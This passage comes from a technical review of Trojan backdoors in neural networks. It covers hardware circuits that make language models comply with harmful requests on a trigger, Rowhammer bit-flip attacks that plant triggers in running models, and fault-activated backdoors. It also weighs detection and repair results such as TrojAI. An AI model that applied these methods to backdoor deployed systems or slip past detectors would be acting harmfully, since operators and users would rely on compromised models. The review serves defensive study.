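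| Comply with harmful requests | Qwen2.5-3B | 3.1% | 82.4% |
| Comply with harmful requests | Llama-2-7B | 0.0% | 82.0% |

The abstract gives a maximum of 99.5%, slightly below the figure in the table. It also mentions three models and three tasks, but GPT-2-XL was tested on only one task. All three models are small and fairly old. In further tests on models with 16 and 70 billion parameters, success rates ranged from 69% to 96%.

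In one variant, the trigger appears in the model's own output rather than the user's prompt. An accelerator processes the prompt and the output in separate phases, so the circuit can respond only to the output. For example, a user might ask for a good AI assistant, and the Trojan would activate when the model wrote "OpenAI". A filter that checks prompts would not find the trigger. In the main test of this variant, the model refused to continue in at least 99.7% of cases. In a separate test with "OpenAI" as the trigger, the rate was 76%, and the Trojan never activated on prompts about similar companies.

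The one successful defense was BEAT, a test that sends queries to the finished system and compares its replies with normal refusals. It detected more than 90% of triggered harmful requests when the payload began with the first word of the reply, but at most 12% when the payload began later.

### Simulation, programmable chips and finished silicon

None of the four studies in the next table reports a manufactured chip that contains the Trojan.

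| Study | Test of the attack's success | Test of the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Clements and Lao | Software | None, only a sketch |
| Warnecke and colleagues | Programmable chip | The same programmable chip |
| Amgain, Lobo and colleagues | Image models with the circuit's effect included | Design translated into gates, with estimates of area and power |
| Amgain, Paria and colleagues | Language models with the circuit's effect included | Design compiled for a programmable chip, and a logic simulation |

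*Evil from Within* has the strongest evidence, because a commercial accelerator design on a real board produced the wrong answers. Warnecke and colleagues expect the attack to carry over easily to fixed chips, since Google's accelerators have a similar structure, but they did not test this.

For language models, researchers have not yet shown that an attack succeeds when the Trojan circuit carries it out. Amgain, Paria and colleagues measured success on models with billions of parameters, but they added the circuit to an open-source design that runs a model with about 260,000 parameters. The circuit used four more logic elements and six more one-bit memory cells, and increased estimated power by 0.07%. In simulation it overwrote the intended values, but they did not test whether this produces the attacker's text.

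The claims about detection should be read with the same care. Amgain, Lobo and colleagues write that nobody could tell the altered chip from a clean one, but they did not run logic tests, which feed a chip many inputs to provoke rare behaviour, or take side-channel measurements. Amgain, Paria and colleagues ran up to 100,000 random inputs in simulation without activating the payload. They explain why two kinds of automated design check should miss the circuit, but they give no detection rates for either and also left out physical measurements. Warnecke and colleagues discuss inspecting a finished chip but do not report doing so.

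### Ways to inspect the hardware

A design review can find a malicious circuit before manufacture if the reviewer can read the design, but vendors often prevent reviewers from reading it. For example, the accelerator that Warnecke and colleagues altered is available on a public site, but it is encrypted.

Software can do part of the review. In *Hardware Trojan Design and Detection with Formal Verification to Deep Neural Network*, Chen, Huang and colleagues applied formal verification to a Trojan in a neural-network circuit. Formal verification proves mathematically whether a design has a stated property. Such a proof helps only if an honest party carries it out, and in the scenario Warnecke and colleagues describe, the designer may be the attacker.

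Language models can now help to write the tests. In *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026) used an automated system that does this on one module of NVIDIA's open-source accelerator. The system found that the module accepts configuration requests without checking who sent them, and in simulation 30 of 31 test requests passed through to other parts of the chip. This is not a Trojan but a missing safeguard, which the rest of a system may provide. A tool that finds a missing check may still fail to detect a Trojan made of a few extra gates that look like ordinary arithmetic.

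Even a perfect review of the design cannot detect changes made at the factory. To find them, an inspector has to photograph the chip layer by layer with an electron microscope, reconstruct the circuit from the pictures and recognise the Trojan in it. Warnecke and colleagues consider this out of reach for almost everyone. A state could afford it, but only for a few samples.

Side-channel testing is less laborious. The inspector measures a chip's power use, timing or electromagnetic emissions and looks for signs of extra circuitry. But Trojan-free chips from the same factory also differ slightly, and this variation can hide a small Trojan. Most methods also need a trusted chip for comparison, which does not exist if the designer put the Trojan in every copy. A Trojan that adds 3.39% to the power use should be easier to find than one that adds 0.01%, so detection may depend on the accelerator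 as much as on the Trojan. Clements and Lao suggest, but did not test, training networks to resist adversarial examples, which might force an attacker to alter more neurons and so build a larger, more visible circuit.

A buyer could also run the same model on accelerators from two suppliers and compare the results. None of these studies tried this. The closest is a proposal by Warnecke and colleagues to compare the accelerator's outputs with those of the same quantised model run in software.

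How well this works should depend on the attack. Swapped weights are present on every run and could shift the scores slightly even for ordinary pictures, so comparing exact scores might reveal them without the trigger. The *HAMLOCK* circuit changes nothing until the trigger appears, so the operator would have to compare the two chips on live inputs, as with a Trojan added by a compiler.

Comparing the outputs of accelerators from two suppliers requires a second accelerator for every decision, and Trojan-free chips can give slightly different results because they round differently. The suppliers may also have bought the same circuit block or used the same factory, in which case both chips could contain the same Trojan.

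For buyers who cannot inspect the chip at all, Warnecke and colleagues suggest changing the order in which the weights reach it. Their circuit would remain in the chip but could no longer make the swap in the right place.

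## Memory faults that change a running model

To run a model, a computer copies its weights from the stored file into main memory. An attacker who can cause a physical fault in that memory can change the weights without altering the file or the chip's design. Even if the city's road-sign classifier passed every check on its file and ran on an accelerator that had not been tampered with, a few altered bits in memory could give the running copy a Trojan.

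A memory-fault attack falls between the neuron-level and hardware-based families. It changes weights, as editing the model file does, but by physical means and without a malicious circuit. By the six questions used earlier, it is neuron-level. In practice, its classification matters less than its location, because the Trojan exists only in memory and inspecting the file or the chip will not reveal it.

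### How far one flip can move a weight

Main memory holds each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells lie in rows. The charge leaks, so the memory refreshes it regularly, usually every 64 milliseconds. Rapid, repeated access to one row makes cells in neighbouring rows leak faster. If a cell loses too much charge before the next refresh, its bit flips. Researchers call this effect Rowhammer. The attacker's program only has to access its own memory, but the victim's data must be in a nearby row of the same memory chip. The usual scenario is a cloud server that several customers share.

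The effect of a flip depends on the number format. A common 8-bit format stores a weight as a whole number from −128 to 127, which the program multiplies by a fixed scale. Its highest bit counts as −128 and the others as 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The 32-bit floating-point format combines its sign, exponent and fraction bits like this:

weight = (−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 127) × (1 + fraction)

A weight of 0.75 has an exponent of 126 and a fraction of 0.5, which gives 2⁻¹ × 1.5.

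| Original weight | Bit that flips | New value |
|---|---|---|
| 12 (8-bit) | Lowest | 13 |
| 12 (8-bit) | Second highest | 76 |
| 12 (8-bit) | Highest | −116 |
| 0.75 (32-bit) | Second bit of the fraction | 0.875 |
| 0.75 (32-bit) | Lowest bit of the exponent | 1.5 |
| 0.75 (32-bit) | Highest bit of the exponent | About 2.55 × 10³⁸ |

Flipping one bit changes an 8-bit weight by at most 128 steps, but it can make a 32-bit weight so large that the network stops working.

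Models with 8-bit weights usually keep a few other values, such as biases, in a more precise format. Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, flipped random single bits in an image classifier. A flip in one of the more precise values lowered accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points, while a flip in an 8-bit weight did not lower it. Their attack, CoarseHammer, uses such flips to reduce models to guessing, and the attacker doesn't need to know any weights. This is sabotage rather than a Trojan, because the model also fails on ordinary inputs. Planting a Trojan is harder, because the flips must leave the model's answers to ordinary inputs intact.

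### From calculated flips to real ones

*Fault Injection Attack on Deep Neural Network* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2017) describes an early attack that changes as few weights as possible to make a network misclassify one chosen input. Accuracy on other inputs fell only slightly, according to *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (Tol, Islam and colleagues, 2021). The attack works only on the chosen input, so it gives the attacker no trigger to add to other inputs.

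*TBT* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) added a reusable trigger. The attack, called Targeted Bit Trojan, starts with the neurons that most influence the score for the attacker's label. It optimises a patch that makes those neurons respond strongly, then adjusts some of the weights in the last layer until images with the patch receive the attacker's label and clean images keep their own. Finally, it compares the old and new weights bit by bit to find which bits the attacker has to flip.

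In the best-known result, flipping 84 of the 88 million bits in ResNet-18 gave an attack success rate of 92% but reduced clean accuracy from 91.9% to 82.3%. Keeping clean accuracy at 89.1% took 413 flips. Rakin and colleagues calculated these flips but did not produce them in memory.

ProFlip (2021) searched for more effective bits to flip. Roy, Wang and colleagues report in *ROBBIN* (2026) that ProFlip needs 12 flips for ResNet-20. They compare this with 84 for the Targeted Bit Trojan, but that figure is for ResNet-18, which has about 40 times as many bits.

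Tol and colleagues were the first to plant a Trojan by flipping bits in real memory, and they found that most published lists of bit flips were impossible to carry out. In a 128 MB block of memory, only 0.036% of the cells could flip. An operating system moves data in pages of 4 KB (32,768 bits). The attacker can influence which physical page holds a piece of the model but cannot choose which cells in that page can flip.

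Tol and colleagues estimated the odds for a block of 32,768 pages with 34 weak cells in each:

- **One chosen bit:** a page has a weak cell in the right place with probability 34/32,768, or about 1 in 1,000. The attacker is almost certain to find a suitable page.
- **Two chosen bits in the same page:** the probability is 34/32,768 × 33/32,767, or about one in a million. The chance of finding a suitable page in the whole block is 3%.
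- **Three chosen bits in the same page:** the chance falls to 0.003%.

The Targeted Bit Trojan changes only the last layer, which fits in one memory page in a small network. When Tol and colleagues applied it to ResNet-20, it required 44 bit flips, but the memory could produce only one of them, so the attack success rate fell from 95.4% to 4.7%.

Their own method allows at most one flip per page and spreads the flips across the network. With 10 flips among 2.2 million bits, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of triggered images, and clean accuracy fell from 91.8% to 89.0%. (The paper's slightly better figures of 94.6% and 91.2% are calculated results.) Larger models needed many more flips, with 1,475 for ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. At about 0.4 seconds per flip, that would take roughly ten minutes, after a much slower search for weak cells.

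OneFlip needs to flip only one bit in a model with 32-bit weights. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, reversed the usual order by choosing the bit first and then designing a trigger to suit it. They look in the last layer for a weight that one flip would raise above 1, for example from 0.75 to 1.5. Most weights in that layer lie between −1 and 1, so the altered weight is unusually large. They then optimise a faint pattern that raises the output of the neuron this weight multiplies, for example from 0.1 to 10. The neuron now adds 10 × 1.5 = 15 to the score for the attacker's label and less to the others.

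The attack succeeded 99.6% of the time on average across four datasets and lowered clean accuracy by an average of 0.06 percentage points. It needs both the trigger and the flip. On CIFAR-10, the trigger alone worked on 14% of images and the flip alone on 10%, the rate expected from guessing. Suitable weights are common, making up 789 of the 5,120 in the CIFAR-10 model's last layer. Li and colleagues still rate the practical risk as low, because the attacker has to obtain the model and run a program on the same physical machine.

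| Attack | Change to the model | What the attacker must know | Flips in real memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Wei and colleagues (2017) | A few weights | The weights, to choose which to change | No |
| Targeted Bit Trojan | 84 to 413 bits for ResNet-18 | Architecture, weights and number format; some test images | No |
| ProFlip | 12 bits for ResNet-20 | Architecture and weights; some clean images | No |
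| *Don't Knock!* | 10 bits for ResNet-20 | Architecture, weights and weak memory cells; some test images | Yes |
| OneFlip | 1 bit | Architecture, weights and weak memory cells; some clean images | Yes |

Other researchers have relaxed some of these conditions. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* describes a Trojan for quantised models that needs only one bit flip. In *Tossing in the Dark*, Wang, Tang and colleagues plant a Trojan at run time with only partial knowledge of the model.

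### Why the number of intended flips is misleading

An attack with a low flip count can still be difficult because the count includes only the flips that the attacker wants. Accessing a row rapidly can flip every weak cell nearby, and the unwanted flips also change the model. Roy and colleagues tested three ordinary memory modules and found at least one weak cell in 7.1%, 36.7% and 60.9% of their pages, respectively.

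They then tested OneFlip on all three. These are the results for VGG-16, which had a clean accuracy of 93.3% before the attack:

| Memory module | Clean accuracy after OneFlip | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | 75.2% | 77.3% |
| Micron | 52.5% | 85.6% |
| Samsung | 66.7% | 70.1% |

An owner would notice losses this large. The Samsung module had the most weak pages but not the worst result, because the damage depends on which bits the unwanted flips change. The *Don't Knock!* method also caused far more flips than planned. On the Micron module, the attack on an 8-bit VGG-16 was meant to flip one bit in each of 112 pages, but it caused 3,409 flips.

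The comparison may be somewhat unfair to OneFlip. Roy and colleagues gave every method a trigger of the same size and position, whereas the original attack uses a program to determine where to change the image. They also used the same hammering settings throughout, and gentler settings might cause fewer unwanted flips.

ROBBIN, the paper's own attack, plans for the unwanted flips. The attacker first maps every cell that flips on the target machine. For each promising part of the model, a program tests several weak memory pages by applying all the flips each page would cause and measuring the resulting model. It keeps the page that raises the attack success rate most without reducing clean accuracy below a set limit. The attack succeeded on about 90% of triggered images on all three modules, and clean accuracy stayed above 83%. The 8-bit versions used between 70 and 434 flips, so an attack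 with hundreds of flips can be more reliable than one built on a single flip.

The attacker has to repeat the mapping for each memory module, even when two modules are the same model. The flips also account for only part of the 90%. Without them, the trigger produced the attacker's label on 62% of images for the 8-bit ResNet-20 and 49% for the 32-bit version, so much of the effect comes from the trigger acting as an ordinary adversarial patch.

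### Processors and graphics units that share memory

A separate graphics card has its own memory, so faults in the computer's main memory do not affect the weights on the card. But in many laptops and small devices, the processor and graphics unit share one memory. *BridgeHammer* (Wang, Roy and Fei, 2026) showed on an Intel chip of this kind that a program on the processor can plant a Trojan in a model running on the graphics unit.

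They planned the flips with ROBBIN. The difficulty was timing, because the software prepares the model for the graphics unit in several stages. The attacker has to pause the victim's program twice, once to move the chosen weights onto weak memory pages and once to flip the bits before the first prediction. The results on CIFAR-10 were:

| Model | Weights | Flips | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Attack success rate |
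|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 8-bit | 70 | 90.5% | 82.8% | 89.7% |
| VGG-16 | 8-bit | 319 | 92.0% | 91.5% | 90.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 8-bit | 1,513 | 90.9% | 87.3% | 84.4% |
| ResNet-20 | 32-bit | 359 | 91.3% | 85.0% | 90.0% |
| VGG-16 | 32-bit | 496 | 93.3% | 85.9% | 90.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 32-bit | 1,701 | 96.1% | 85.1% | 88.7% |

Only the 8-bit VGG-16 kept nearly all its accuracy. The 32-bit ResNet-50 lost 11 points, which a routine test of the running system should reveal. The attack also relies on the strong assumption that the attacker can pause the victim's program. Operating systems normally prevent one user from pausing another user's programs. Wang, Roy and Fei tested only one Intel platform.

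### A fault as the trigger

A physical fault can also activate a Trojan that is already in the model. *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues, 2026) describes one such attack, called LATCH. The attacker first plants the Trojan by poisoning the training data or editing the weights. Later, without altering the input image, the attacker uses a brief electromagnetic pulse or drop in voltage near the chip to change one byte of an intermediate result, which makes the model output the attacker's chosen label.

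OneFlip, a Rowhammer attack, starts with a clean model file. A fault plants the Trojan, which the attacker can then activate as often as they like with a pattern in the image. In LATCH, the Trojan is already in the file and a fault activates it, so each activation needs a new fault. LATCH also requires the attacker to be close to the device.

Hommes and colleagues tested small image classifiers on a common microcontroller. Changing the right byte made the model give the attacker's label every time, but electromagnetic pulses produced that change in only 13% to 34% of attempts on models that read handwritten digits and 5.8% on a CIFAR-10 model. Voltage drops were more reliable in most tests, with success rates of up to 100%.

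Hommes and colleagues also ran four detection methods, including Neural Cleanse. When the fault changed an input pixel, all four methods detected the Trojan in the digit model and three detected it in the CIFAR-10 model. When the fault changed a value in the second layer, one method detected it in the digit model and none did in the CIFAR-10 model. Most of these methods look for a pattern in the input, and there is none when the fault is in the second layer.

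### Protecting the weights in memory

**Error-correcting memory** stores extra bits that let it repair small errors in the data. Li and colleagues say it makes Rowhammer more difficult but is uncommon in consumer machines. Rakin and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which Rowhammer bypassed it. None of the Trojan studies above reports a successful attack on memory with error correction turned on, so it should at least make such attacks harder. Newer memory also refreshes rows near those that a program accesses unusually often, but several of these attacks worked despite that protection.

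**Avoiding weak pages** takes away the attacker's chance to flip the model's bits. Roy and colleagues mapped the weak pages on the Micron module and kept the model out of them. Clean accuracy returned to 91%, and the attack success rate fell to the level of the trigger alone. A complete ban would exclude between 7% and 61% of the pages on the three modules. Banning only the weakest pages would exclude fewer, but an attacker might adapt. An owner can also stop running other people's programs on the same machine, although Tol and colleagues note that web pages and network traffic have caused Rowhammer flips too.

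**Integrity checks** compare a fingerprint of the weights in memory with a known one. Wang, Roy and Fei calculated a SHA-256 fingerprint, a standard checksum, just before the first prediction. This check can detect the flips that BridgeHammer makes. It took 2.4 milliseconds for the smallest model and 206 milliseconds for one with 24.3 MB of weights. At that rate, a 10 GB model would take about a minute and a half. A single check cannot detect later faults, and Li and colleagues point out that an attacker can act between periodic checks. Checking before every prediction removes most of that opportunity but slows the model. Tol and colleagues estimate that the RADAR method would add up to 40% to the running time of ResNet-20 if it covered every bit.

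A fingerprint of the weights does not detect LATCH, because the fault changes a temporary result rather than the weights. Hommes and colleagues made the chip copy each value twice with different random offsets and compare the results. No fault succeeded in 500 single-pulse attempts, but two matching faults could still defeat the comparison.

**Reloading the weights** from disk removes a Trojan that exists only in memory, along with the evidence. Roy and colleagues warn that an auditor who reloads the model before testing it will examine a clean copy. An investigator should therefore save the weights from memory first and compare them with the file. Restarting the program may not remove the Trojan, because operating systems keep recently used files in memory. Tol and colleagues explain that the system can keep supplying the altered copy until it reads the file from disk again. Li and colleagues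 found that the same memory cells could still flip after a reboot, so the attacker can also repeat the attack.

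## What each family costs the attacker and how well it survives

Jin and colleagues rate the five families on how hard each attack is to carry out, how hard it is to defend against, and how "universal" it is, which seems to mean how many different deployed models it can affect:

| Family | Attack | Defence | Universality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-driven | Easy | Difficult | Lowest |
| Model-based | Easy | Difficult | Lower |
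| Library-based | Easy | Easy | Highest |
| Neuron-level | Difficult | Difficult | Middle |
| Hardware-based | Difficult | Easy | Higher |

The ratings in the table come without a scale or measurements, so they reflect only the raters' judgement. Other studies support some of the ratings and cast doubt on others.

### Difficulty of attack

Data-driven and model-based attacks are easy when the payload is simple. Souly and colleagues needed 250 documents to make a language model produce gibberish, and Haryati and Zychlinski took about three hours on one computer to train an adapter that leaks passwords. A more specific payload can be much harder to plant through data. Hu and colleagues tried to plant a working command with 250 documents, and the attack failed every time.

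The "easy" rating for library-based attacks describes writing the code. A malicious chat template, for example, needs fewer than ten extra lines. The rating seems to leave out the difficulty of getting the code into software that other people trust.

The rating "difficult" is too strong for neuron-level attacks that edit a file. Hong and colleagues edited simple image networks in a few minutes. Reese and colleagues describe BadEdit, which treats part of a language model as a store of facts and changes what the model retrieves when the trigger appears in the input. BadEdit needs only 15 clean examples and a poisoned version of each, and its success rate was often close to 100% on models with 1.5 and 6 billion parameters. The rating still suits bit flips, which require a program on the victim's machine and a map of its weak memory cells. It also suits hardware-based attacks, because few people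 can alter a chip.

### Difficulty of defence

The survey describes hardware-based Trojans as easy to defend against but also lists "hard to detect" among their advantages. Both can be true if a defender can avoid the Trojan without finding it, and Jin and colleagues suggest using devices from different suppliers. But they also write that defence depends mainly on the result of detection, and that few methods exist for detecting hardware Trojans. Defence is therefore easy only for a buyer who has a second chip with an independent design and manufacturer.

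The "easy" rating for library-based Trojans probably reflects the survey's examples. Jin and colleagues say that these attacks have so far relied on conventional software flaws, which developers can patch. The rating does not suit ImpNet, because Clifford and colleagues think that only reading the compiler line by line would reveal its code. A bad library is easy to replace once someone has found it, but if its loss code was altered, the Trojan remains in the model's weights after the library is replaced.

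The evidence for the three "difficult" ratings is better. Filters missed many poisoned examples, and no repair method worked reliably on Trojans in the weights.

### Reach and control

The next table compares the families on the basis of the attacks described so far.

| Family | Main cost | Systems reached | Control over the payload | What an inspector must examine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-driven | Making examples and getting them into a dataset | Every model that learns from the dataset | High for a fixed label, lower for a complex action | Training data, weights |
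| Model-based | A training run of hours or days | Everyone who reuses the model | High, because the attacker can test it first | Weights |
| Library-based | Getting code into trusted software | Every model the software trains, compiles or runs | Exact for an added branch, lower if the model must learn the payload | Source code, compiled program, weights |
| Neuron-level | Minutes or hours of editing, or access to the victim's machine | Copies of one file or design, or one running model | High for edited files, lower for bit flips | Weights, computational graph, memory |
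| Hardware-based | Access to a chip's design, manufacture or configuration | Every device with the chip, but often only for one model | High if the attacker knows the model | Chip |

Jin and colleagues give data-driven attacks the lowest universality because poisoned examples transfer poorly between datasets. For example, a mislabelled stop sign is useless in a collection of medical scans. But this rating is doubtful if universality is measured by the number of systems reached, because many developers may train on the same web text and poisoned examples do not depend on a particular architecture.

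The "highest" rating for libraries is more convincing, since one compiler serves many models. For hardware, the rating depends on the payload. The Trojan in a memory controller needs no information about the model's parameters, but the attacker cannot choose which wrong answer the model gives. *HAMLOCK* gives the attacker that choice, but only if the attacker has edited the model. Attackers often face this trade-off between reach and control. ImpNet largely avoids it, because the compiler reads each model's graph before adding the branch.

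### What each Trojan survives

An owner who suspects a Trojan can try five remedies. The table assumes that each one changes a single thing and leaves the rest of the system as it was:

- **Clean fine-tuning** continues training on clean data.
- **Retraining from scratch** discards the weights but keeps the model's design, and uses clean data.
- **Reloading** restores the first finished weights that the model's developer saved.
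- **Replacing the software** includes compiling the model again.
- **Moving to another chip** means one without the malicious circuit.

T marks a result that researchers tested and I marks an inference from the Trojan's location.

| Trojan | Clean fine-tuning | Retraining from scratch | Reloading | Replacing the software | Another chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data | Varies (T) | Gone (T) | Survives (I) | Survives (I) | Survives (I) |
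| Trained into a shared model | Varies (T) | Gone (I) | Survives (I) | Survives (I) | Survives (I) |
| Altered loss code | Returns (T) | Returns (T) | Survives (I) | Survives (I) | Survives (I) |
| Branch added by a compiler | Returns (I) | Returns (I) | Survives (I) | Gone (I) | Survives (I) |
| Edited weights | Varies (T) | Gone (T) | Gone (I) | Survives (I) | Survives (I) |
| Operations added to the graph | Survives (I) | Survives (T) | Survives (I) | Survives (I) | Survives (I) |
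| Bits flipped in memory | Gone (I) | Gone (I) | Gone (I) | Gone (I) | Gone (I) |
| Circuit that swaps weights | Survives (T) | Gone (I) | Survives (I) | Survives (I) | Gone (I) |
| Split between model and chip | Survives (T) | Gone (I) | Gone (I) | Survives (I) | Gone (T) |

A Trojan in a model's weights survives a change of software or chips. Reloading an earlier version helps only if someone edited a finished file, because a model that learned the Trojan during its original training never had a clean version. An owner can detect an edit by comparing the file's checksum with the original's, although Jin and colleagues caution that legitimate operations can also change the file.

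Fine-tuning on clean examples doesn't always remove a Trojan because it may barely change the weights that respond to the trigger. It almost removed the Trojan from the digit-reading networks, but the Trojan in Hu and colleagues' largest agent still worked after three stages of clean training. Abbasi and colleagues write that edited weights and bit flips often survive simple fine-tuning. Handcrafted edits usually survived when the new data resembled the old data, but one vanished after a single epoch of training on a different country's road signs.

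**Software.** To remove a Trojan planted by altered loss code, the developer has to replace the library and then retrain the model. Retraining with the altered library plants the Trojan again, as it did in Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's tests of both fine-tuning and training from scratch, while replacing the library alone leaves the existing Trojan in the weights. A branch added by a malicious compiler is outside the weights, so recompiling the model with a clean compiler removes it. Moving the model to another chip does not help if the same compiler prepares it for that chip.

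A genuine compiler can activate a Trojan hidden in a shared model. Such Trojans are an exception to the row for shared models because changing the compiler or processor can disable them. In one test, this reduced the attack success rate to about the level of guessing, but Trojans in other prepared models still worked with several compilers.

**Graph.** The Trojan's operations have no weights, so neither retraining the network nor reloading its weights removes them. In the test with celebrity faces, they survived retraining from scratch, so they would also survive fine-tuning, which is a milder test. The owner has to replace the network's design to remove the Trojan.

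**Memory.** Any remedy that starts from the clean file works against flipped bits, but the system may keep the altered copy in its cache, and the attacker can flip the bits again. Abbasi and colleagues describe files that an attacker prepares so that one later flip activates a Trojan. Reloading such a file undoes the flip, but the attacker needs only one more to reactivate the Trojan.

**Circuit.** The weight-swapping circuit doesn't change the stored model file, so reloading it doesn't remove the attack. New software might disable the circuit by changing where the weights sit in memory. Retraining from scratch should make the stored replacement weights useless, but the attacker could load new ones. *HAMLOCK*'s circuit monitors edited neurons that the original model lacks, so restoring the original should disable the attack. In tests without the altered hardware, the edited models almost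 never gave the attacker's label.

### Model-level detection in the TrojAI programme

Reese and colleagues provide the largest body of evidence on whether a buyer can find a Trojan in a finished model. Their programme, TrojAI, built 19,264 models for its test rounds and put Trojans in about half of them. The models ranged from tiny malware classifiers to language models with 9 billion parameters, but only 194 were large language models.

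Most rounds covered one task, such as recognising road signs or answering questions, but one combined three language tasks. Research teams received labelled example models and wrote programs to detect Trojans. NIST ran these programs on hidden test models, without internet access. It also kept a further set of models to check whether teams had tuned their detectors to the test. Later rounds supplied fewer examples, sometimes one clean and one Trojaned model.

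The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen Trojaned model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

Weight analysis trains a classifier to recognise Trojaned models from statistics of their weights, such as the average and spread. The table compares one team's results with the best results that Reese and colleagues list under trigger inversion for the same rounds.

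| Round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Agent crossing a simple lava grid | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Agent crossing random lava grids | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Android malware | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Botnet traffic | 0.72 | 0.71 |

The label "trigger inversion" is imprecise here, because the method Reese and colleagues describe for the lava agents measures how an agent's decisions respond to small changes in its observations and doesn't search for a trigger.

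Weight analysis is fast once someone has trained the classifier, but it depends heavily on how similar the models are. Another weight-analysis method scored 0.96 on an object-detection round with two model designs and one dataset, but 0.52 on the more varied 2023 round. It also did poorly on models that started training from different random weights, because the order of neurons in a layer is then arbitrary. Sorting the weights by size raised its score on one set of digit-recognition networks from 0.54 to 0.87, but lowered its score on one group of road-scene classifiers from 1.00 to 0.80, because sorting discards the weights' positions.

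Trigger inversion worked better on large models. The best scores were 0.86 to 0.93 for image classifiers and 0.92 to 0.95 for the earlier language tasks. But trigger inversion takes far more computation. In one object-detection round, teams had ten minutes per model, while several existing scanners needed about 50 hours.

#### Perfect scores on language models

Four teams scored 1.00 in the first large language model round, which had only 12 test models. The winning method, BAIT, looks for the payload instead of the trigger. If a model has been trained to produce one fixed sentence, each word of that sentence makes the next one very likely. BAIT tries possible first words and checks whether the model gives unusually high probability to the words that follow. This works for a fixed sentence but is less suited to a payload that varies, such as an advertisement written to match the user's question.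 Reese and colleagues later trained models with that payload because the fixed responses had been too easy to detect.

They also tested detectors on Trojans that worked less reliably. For question-answering models, the median AUC fell by less than 0.05. For the large language models, results varied widely for the four detectors that had scored perfectly, and the worst fell to about the level of guessing. Despite the perfect scores, Reese and colleagues conclude that traditional detection is obsolete for today's largest models.

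#### Transfer to new models

Some detectors failed even on other rounds of the same task. One team did well on the third image-classification round but poorly on the second and fourth. Another team's detectors transferred better with each round. Moving detectors from images to text usually took substantial new work. Exceptions included the detector for lava agents, which scored 0.98 on the random grids without adjustment.

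High scores can also mislead a buyer because half of the test models had Trojans. Suppose a detector finds 90% of Trojaned models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. In that test, 90% of the models it flags are Trojaned, but the share falls below 1% if only one model in 1,000 has a Trojan.

### Incomplete removal

Reese and colleagues measured removal with a score called fidelity:

fidelity = (share of attack success removed) × (share of normal performance kept)

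If a repair cuts the attack success rate from 100% to 20% and accuracy from 90% to 81%, its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. For a clean model, fidelity is just the second factor, the fraction of accuracy kept.

The language-model repair with the best average fidelity scored 0.52, and the Trojans still worked 66% of the time after it. Another team reduced the attack success rate to about 40%, but its models then scored 25% on a four-option general-knowledge test, the same as guessing. An entry named after the organisers' example program achieved a fidelity of 0.45, not far below the best.

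Results for images were much better. One method used 300 reference images to correct the model's internal activations while it ran. It reduced the attack success rate to 7%, while Trojaned models still classified 96% of clean images correctly and clean models 98%. Reese and colleagues report its fidelity as 0.97 in one place and 0.94 in another. The method suppresses the Trojan during use but doesn't remove it from the weights. Pruning weights achieved a fidelity of 0.52 and reduced the accuracy of clean models to 51%.

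A low attack success rate after repair may also be temporary. Childress and colleagues cite work in which models repaired by pruning or unlearning quickly regained a high rate after exposure to a small amount of poisoned data.

### Families outside the tests

TrojAI planted its Trojans mainly by training on poisoned data, from scratch or by fine-tuning. Its results therefore apply best to data-driven and model-based Trojans, which can leave the same traces in the weights. Reese and colleagues describe direct weight edits but do not name a round that used them, and they excluded architectural Trojans.

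Childress and colleagues write that Round 15 introduced structural Trojans, but elsewhere say the TrojAI challenges had not extensively tested such attacks. The programme's report supports the second statement and lists Round 15 as a question-answering round.

A detector that examines only the supplied model cannot find a branch that a compiler adds later, a bit that flips in memory or a circuit in the chip. When a Trojan is split between model and chip, the model file contains the edited weights, so weight analysis might detect them, although trigger inversion found nothing.

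### Why success rates from different papers cannot be ranked

Papers calculate the attack success rate in different ways. Abbasi and colleagues define it over the whole test set, including images that belong to the target class. Suppose a trigger works on 80% of images from other classes and the model labels every target-class image correctly. With two equally common classes, the rate is 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 80% = 90%. With 100, it is 80.2%, although the trigger is equally effective. Excluding target-class images gives 80% in both cases.

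The payloads differ too. Hu and colleagues counted a prompt as a success if the command appeared at least once in 32 tries, while an image attack usually gets one try. In object detection, success may mean that the model misses an object. Success rates are also hard to interpret without a baseline. In one of Roy and colleagues' tests, the trigger worked on most images before any bits had flipped.

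Some success rates are calculated, and others are measured on working systems. The Targeted Bit Trojan almost stopped working when Tol and colleagues allowed only the bit flips that real memory could produce. Researchers may also select models by success rate. The first TrojAI round for large language models included only Trojans that worked more than 95% of the time, so their high rates reflect that selection.

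Detection results are also hard to compare. Jin and colleagues' comparison of detectors puts accuracy, F1 scores (which account for both missed Trojans and false alarms) and error rates in one column. A detector listed at "nearly 100%" may have been tested only on Trojans triggered by simple patches, while one with a lower figure may have been tested on Trojans designed to evade it.

Abbasi and colleagues note that the field lacks standard benchmarks across tasks. Until they exist, comparisons within one study are safer than comparisons between studies, provided the attacks face the same models, data and defences. Even then, the set-up can favour one method, as the choice of trigger may have done in Roy and colleagues' comparison of bit-flip attacks.

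## A worked assessment of one deployed model

Suppose a recycling firm photographs every item on its sorting belt, and an image classifier labels each item as one of eight materials. Batteries are the most important to label correctly, because one sorted in with the cardboard can start a fire. An attacker might want the classifier to label any battery that has a certain printed mark as "cardboard".

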